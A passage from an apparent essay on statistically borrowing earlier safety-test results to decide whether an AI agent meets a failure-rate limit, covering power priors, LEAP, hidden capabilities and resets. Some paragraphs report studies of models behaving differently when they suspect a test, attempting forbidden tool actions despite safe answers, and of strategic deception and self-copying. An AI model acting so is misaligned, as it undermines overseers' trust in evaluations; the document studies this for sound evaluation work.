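Borrowing will often increase false passes, and the company should say so. In *Bayesian methods*, an article on trial design, the planners of a sepsis trial called Tigris acknowledged that borrowing from an earlier trial gave them a greater than 5% chance of declaring a useless treatment beneficial. They also acknowledged that a stricter threshold would cancel the power gained by borrowing.

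For the agent, a report could include these entries:

| Item | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Raw results | Support: 20 unsafe of 2,000. Agent: 2 unsafe of 50 |
| Result without borrowing | 20% probability that the agent's failure rate is below 3% |
| Weight and reason | 0.15, fixed before the agent tests. Assumes that failure rates in the two contexts typically differ by about half a percentage point, with the evidence for this |
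| Borrowed sample size | 300 tests with 3 failures |
| Result with borrowing | 95% probability that the agent's failure rate is below 3% |
| Tipping point | A weight of 0.147, or about 294 borrowed tests |
| Chance of a false pass | 81% just above the limit, 68% at a true rate of 4%, 54% at 5%, 11% at 10% |

The FDA also asks companies to compare a complex design with simpler ones. For this agent, the simplest alternative is to borrow nothing and allow up to two failures in 50 tests. This is the same rule the company derived from the power prior, so it has the same false-pass rates. A reviewer who would reject the simple version has no reason to accept the rule when it is derived from a power prior.

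## When contexts differ in capabilities nobody has measured

So far the company has treated the agent's failure rate as one unknown number, without asking why the agent might fail more often than the support assistant. One possible reason is that some agent tasks need a capability that no support test measured. In a long session, for instance, the agent may have to remember which files it has already changed. Support conversations are too short to need this, and nobody on the team has thought to test it.

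Let q be the share of agent tasks that need the capability, and r the failure rate on those tasks. If the agent fails on its other tasks as often as the support assistant does, at a rate θₛ, then

agent's failure rate = (1 − q)θₛ + qr

With θₛ at 1%, q at 5% and r at 50%, the agent fails about 3.5% of the time, which is above the company's limit. The table keeps r at 50% and varies the share:

| Share of tasks that need the capability | Agent's failure rate | Chance that 50 tests include no such task | Chance that the agent passes |
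|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 61% | 96% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 36% | 92% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 8% | 75% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 43% |

The last column assumes a discount weight of 0.15, at which the company allows up to two failures in 50 tests.

The support tests contain no information about r, because r doesn't appear in their likelihood. Two million of them would only make the estimate of θₛ more precise. A real sample of 300 agent tasks would include about 15 that need the capability, but the 300 tests borrowed at a weight of 0.15 include none.

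The agent's own two failures are a weak hint that something is wrong, but the company can't tell from them what kind of task to worry about.

### Whether anyone can measure similarity

A sceptic could conclude that the company has no way to measure how similar the two contexts are. It can match tests only on traits it has recorded, and it hasn't recorded this one. Methods that match patients have the same weakness. Schwartz, Ji and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic borrowing from historical controls via the synthetic prior with covariates*, note that researchers must have data on enough patient characteristics, and select enough of them, to control bias. In the vemurafenib trial, a test for the shared mutation could not detect the trait that mattered in colorectal cancer.

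Golchi and Morita's simulations show how much one missing characteristic can matter. They simulated trials of a treatment that had no effect, and added outside patients who differed from those in the trial. The table shows how often each analysis wrongly found a benefit, using a threshold of 95%:

| How the outside patients counted | They differed only in their characteristics | The treatment also helped them |
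|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 6% | 5% |
| Weighted by resemblance | 3% | 35% |
| Weighted by resemblance, with one characteristic missing | 13% | 70% |
| In full | 14% | 85% |

In the middle column, leaving out one characteristic removed almost all the protection that weighting had provided. The last column is closer to the company's situation because the treatment itself worked differently in the outside patients. There, even weighting by all the characteristics produced false positives in 35% of trials. Each figure appears to come from only 100 simulated trials, so differences of a few points may be chance.

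Contexts can also differ in how often a model recognises that it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this can make a model behave worse as well as better, because actions in a simulation have no real consequences. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that ranges from chat to robot control, models with visible reasoning suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes on hazardous tasks but only 6% of continuous-control episodes. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. If suspicion caused that difference, it would make the single-turn results look about 2 percentage points safer than the control results. However, *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites work in which reasoning models that mentioned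 being in a test behaved much as usual.

The sceptic's opponents can reply that an unmeasured capability may still be related to measured ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos could predict many benchmark scores from a few others, but only because other models had already taken the same benchmarks. No such scores exist for a capability nobody has thought of. A correlation across models also doesn't determine how often they fail. Models could rank in the same order on two kinds of task and still fail 1% of the time on one and 50% on the other.

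Failures may also share causes across contexts. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes ReDiR, a safety method that learned from tasks with file tools and was then tested with eight other sets of tools. Attacks on agents built on three model families succeeded 41% to 63% of the time overall without ReDiR, but no more than 13.3% of the time with any set of tools when ReDiR was used. So what the agents learned about safety was not specific to files. For one model the rate was 0% with all eight sets, but a range from 0% to 13.3% is very wide for a company with a 3% limit.

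There is also evidence that safe written answers do not guarantee safe actions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) looked at cases in which a model's written answer was safe and checked whether the model still attempted a forbidden action with its tools. Claude did so in 1.0% of these cases with a system prompt that stressed safety, and GPT-5.2 did so in 79.3% with a prompt that encouraged tool use. A company that knew only the written answers could not have told which of these figures applied to its own system. But the difference was measurable once somebody thought to test for it.

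The best reply to the sceptic is that a random sample of agent tasks will include every kind of task in proportion to its share, even kinds nobody has named. If the company borrowed nothing and allowed two failures in 208 tests, an agent with hidden difficulty on 5% of tasks would pass only 2% of the time, compared with 75% under the rule for 50 tests. The sceptic's argument therefore holds for support tests but not for agent tests drawn from real use. However, the company wanted to borrow so that it could avoid running so many agent tests.

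This reply also depends on where the agent tests come from. If staff invent the tasks, they will leave out what they haven't thought of, and the 8% chance of missing it becomes 100%. *Risky-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on realistic everyday-assistance tasks, revealed kinds of failure that the earlier benchmark AgentHarm had missed. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that risk assessment in nuclear power and aerospace assumes engineers can list in advance most ways a system might fail, which is a poor assumption for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings.

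To win the argument in practice, the sceptic would have to show that hidden capabilities often matter enough to change decisions. A capability needed for 0.1% of tasks can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate, although even that could be too much if the failures were catastrophic. The sceptic's opponents would need a record of successful predictions. To build one, evaluators could take pairs of contexts that both have plenty of tests, predict the failure rate in one from the failure rate in the other and their measured similarities, and count the large errors. Twenty pairs without a large error would still be consistent with large errors in up to 14% of pairs, and bringing that bound below 5% would take 59 pairs without one. More tests in the same two contexts would not make up for having too few pairs, just as they barely raise the discount weight in Pawel and colleagues'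 theorem.

### How well evaluations carry over to deployment

No such record seems to exist for AI safety, but reviewers have judged how far some studies are likely to generalise. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could make a system hard to control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 pairs of study and property to rate. For each pair, three of the paper's authors separately judged whether the study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property and would generalise beyond the experiment, and they settled disagreements by majority vote.

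None of the 25 studies received the top rating, "reasonable", for generalising beyond the experiment. Twenty-four received "proceed with caution" and one "insufficient". Seven received "reasonable" for measuring what they claimed to measure.

These ratings record reasons for doubt, such as artificial tasks or a narrow choice of models. They do not show that the results failed to carry over. Because 24 of the 25 ratings are the same, they also give a company little help in choosing which results to borrow. The reviewers stopped searching in August 2025, so they didn't rate newer and possibly more realistic tests.

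Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties under realistic conditions. The company, for example, can't give an untested agent access to real customer records to see whether it deletes them. It has to use a copy and assume the agent would behave the same way with the originals. This leaves a gap between tests and deployment even if the company borrows no test results from the support assistant.

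### Sorting the old tests

A power prior discounts every old test equally. The latent exchangeability prior, or LEAP, instead tries to find out which old observations are comparable with the new ones. Alt, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LEAP*, assume that the old data are a mixture of classes. With two classes, the likelihood of the old data is

∏ᵢ [γ f(dᵢ; θ₁) + (1 − γ) f(dᵢ; θ₂)]

Here dᵢ is an old observation, γ is the share of old observations that are comparable with the new data, θ₁ is the parameter that governs both those observations and the new data, and θ₂ describes the old observations that aren't comparable. For every way of sorting the old observations into comparable and not comparable, LEAP pools the comparable ones with the new data and leaves out the rest. It then averages the results, giving more weight to the ways of sorting that fit better.

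Alt and colleagues give an example with three old counts, 1, 2 and 6, and ten new counts that average 1.5. Before the new data, each old count has a 50% chance of being comparable to the new ones. Afterwards, the chance is 80% for the 1, 75% for the 2 and 48% for the 6, based on adding up their figures for the eight ways of sorting the old counts into comparable and not comparable. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes the method as another way to let the data choose a borrowing weight.

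In simulations where half of the old patients were comparable, LEAP reduced the mean squared error by about a third relative to no borrowing, while the power prior it was compared with did not reduce it. LEAP did less well on two real psoriasis trials with very similar designs, where it lowered the standard deviation of the estimated effect only from 3.45 to 3.35, while the power prior lowered it to 3.09. When nearly all the old data are comparable, separating them from the rest adds uncertainty for little benefit.

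The company can't apply LEAP to pass/fail counts alone. Suppose the support assistant fails 1% of the time on every task. Its results would look the same if it never failed on 95% of tasks and failed 20% of the time on the other 5%, because each test has a 1% chance of failure either way. Alt and colleagues therefore say the method needs at least one continuous variable, which for AI tests might be the number of steps in a task. They also suggest a cap for large sources, which would again limit the company to about 50 support tests.

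When a capability is hidden, a more basic problem is that LEAP sorts the wrong data. In their simulations, Alt and colleagues assume that all the new observations belong together and only the old ones are mixed. The company's old data come from uniform support tasks, while its new data come from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar agent tasks. LEAP can remove support tests that don't resemble agent tasks, but it can't supply missing tests. In Golchi and Morita's simulations, LEAP also had no special protection against the missing characteristic. Its false-positive rate was 14% when only the patients' characteristics differed, the same as with full borrowing, and 58% when the treatment had also helped the outside patients.

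### Testing the capability directly

Once somebody names the capability, the company can learn about it with only a few tests. If 5% of agent tasks need the capability and the agent fails half of those, 50 random agent tests have a 28% chance of showing no failure from this cause. Ten tests written for the capability have only a 0.1% chance of showing none.

The company can then limit borrowing to the kinds of task that both contexts contain. It would estimate θₛ from the support tests, r from the new tests, and q from descriptions of real agent tasks, which don't need grading. Suppose it counts the support tests in full for the shared tasks, sets the original 50 agent tests aside, and runs 20 new tests of the capability. If q is 5% and the agent fails none of the 20, the probability that its overall failure rate is below 3% is above 99.9%. If it fails 10, the probability is about 20%.

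This is a much better use of old data than discounting all of it, but it assumes that the agent handles the shared tasks as safely as the support assistant does. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to check this by giving a model the same prompts and safety policies twice, once with working tools for transferring money and once without. Only the tools change, so any systematic difference in behaviour must be due to them. The company could run the same comparison with file tools and a few hundred support tasks.

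It could also rerun some of the old support tests on the current model at the same time as the agent tests. *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* recommends collecting old and new medical data at the same time where possible, because the groups are then more likely to be comparable. Software tests are easy to rerun, unlike most medical trials.

Before it borrows safety results, the company should check whether the support assistant was capable of causing harm in those tests. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, warns against counting a system as safe when it merely failed to do anything useful at a risky moment. Suppose the support assistant could have done harm in only 800 of its 2,000 tests, while the agent could have done so in all 50 of its own. Only those 800 tests are then relevant, and they include all 20 failures,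 so the assistant's failure rate is 2.5% instead of 1%. At the same weight of 0.15, the company would borrow 3 failures in 120 tests, and the probability that the agent meets the limit would fall from 95% to 41%.

All this helps only with capabilities someone has listed. A company can extend the list by reading records of real use and asking outsiders to try to break the agent, but it can't show that the list is complete.

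### Assuming a limit on the hidden difference

For whatever remains, the company can state how large a hidden difference it would take to change the decision. This is a tipping-point analysis with q and r in place of the discount weight. If the company counts the support tests in full for familiar tasks and adds the agent's own 50 results, it can deploy only if the share of unfamiliar tasks stays below these values:

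| Failure rate on unfamiliar tasks | Largest share at which the agent still passes |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 18% |
| 25% | about 6.5% |
| 50% | about 3% |
| 100% | about 1.5% |

In every row, the unfamiliar tasks add roughly 1.5 percentage points to the failure rate. Small differences around that point can change the verdict. If half of the unfamiliar tasks fail, the probability that the agent meets the limit is 97% when those tasks make up 3% of its work, about 50% at 4%, and below 1% at 5%.

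A reviewer can judge these numbers more easily than a discount weight. Someone who knows how customers will use the agent may have a view on whether 3% of its tasks could involve something no support test covered. The last row requires no assumption about how badly the agent handles such tasks, but few companies could be sure that more than 98% of a new agent's work is familiar. The assumed limit is still a judgement, like the part of the Ben-David bound that nobody can estimate without answers from the new context.

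The company could instead use a robust mixture prior and start with a high probability that the support tests are irrelevant. For a trial in rheumatoid arthritis, Schwartz and colleagues start with a 75% probability that the old trials are irrelevant. They split the remaining 25% equally between the possibility that the response rates are similar and the possibility that the same patient characteristics predict the response. If the company also started at 75%, with a uniform vague prior, the agent's two failures would lower the probability of irrelevance to 42%. The agent would then have a 66% chance of meeting the limit, which is too low for the company to deploy it.

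However, this approach can miss a problem that affects only a few tasks. If an agent handles 95% of its tasks just like the support assistant, their results will usually look related, and the analysis will then borrow as if the other 5% did not exist. Stating q and r keeps those tasks in the calculation.

### Starting again after a change

The simplest precaution is to set the discount weight to zero whenever the model or its tools change. Jackson and colleagues treat the whole system, including its tools, surrounding software and interfaces, as the unit of risk assessment. On that view, a support assistant that gains access to files becomes a different system. The results in *Mind the GAP* also support setting the weight to zero when a model that could only write answers gains the ability to act.

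A reset prevents old successes from hiding a new problem, but the company would again need at least 98 agent tests without a failure. If it updated the model every month, it would have to repeat those tests each time. It could reduce the testing by deciding in advance which changes trigger a reset. A new model or permission to delete files might trigger one, while a correction to the wording of a menu would not.

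A reset also discards old results that count against the agent. In the earlier example, the support assistant failed 200 of its 2,000 tests and the agent then passed 98 in a row. Borrowing only 50 of those support tests, with 5 failures, would lower the probability that the agent meets the limit from just over 95% to 29%. The company could therefore reset the weight only when the old results would make the agent look safer, and keep a small weight when they would make it look worse. This rule would delay some safe agents, and the company would have to fix the small weight before testing, like any other weight.
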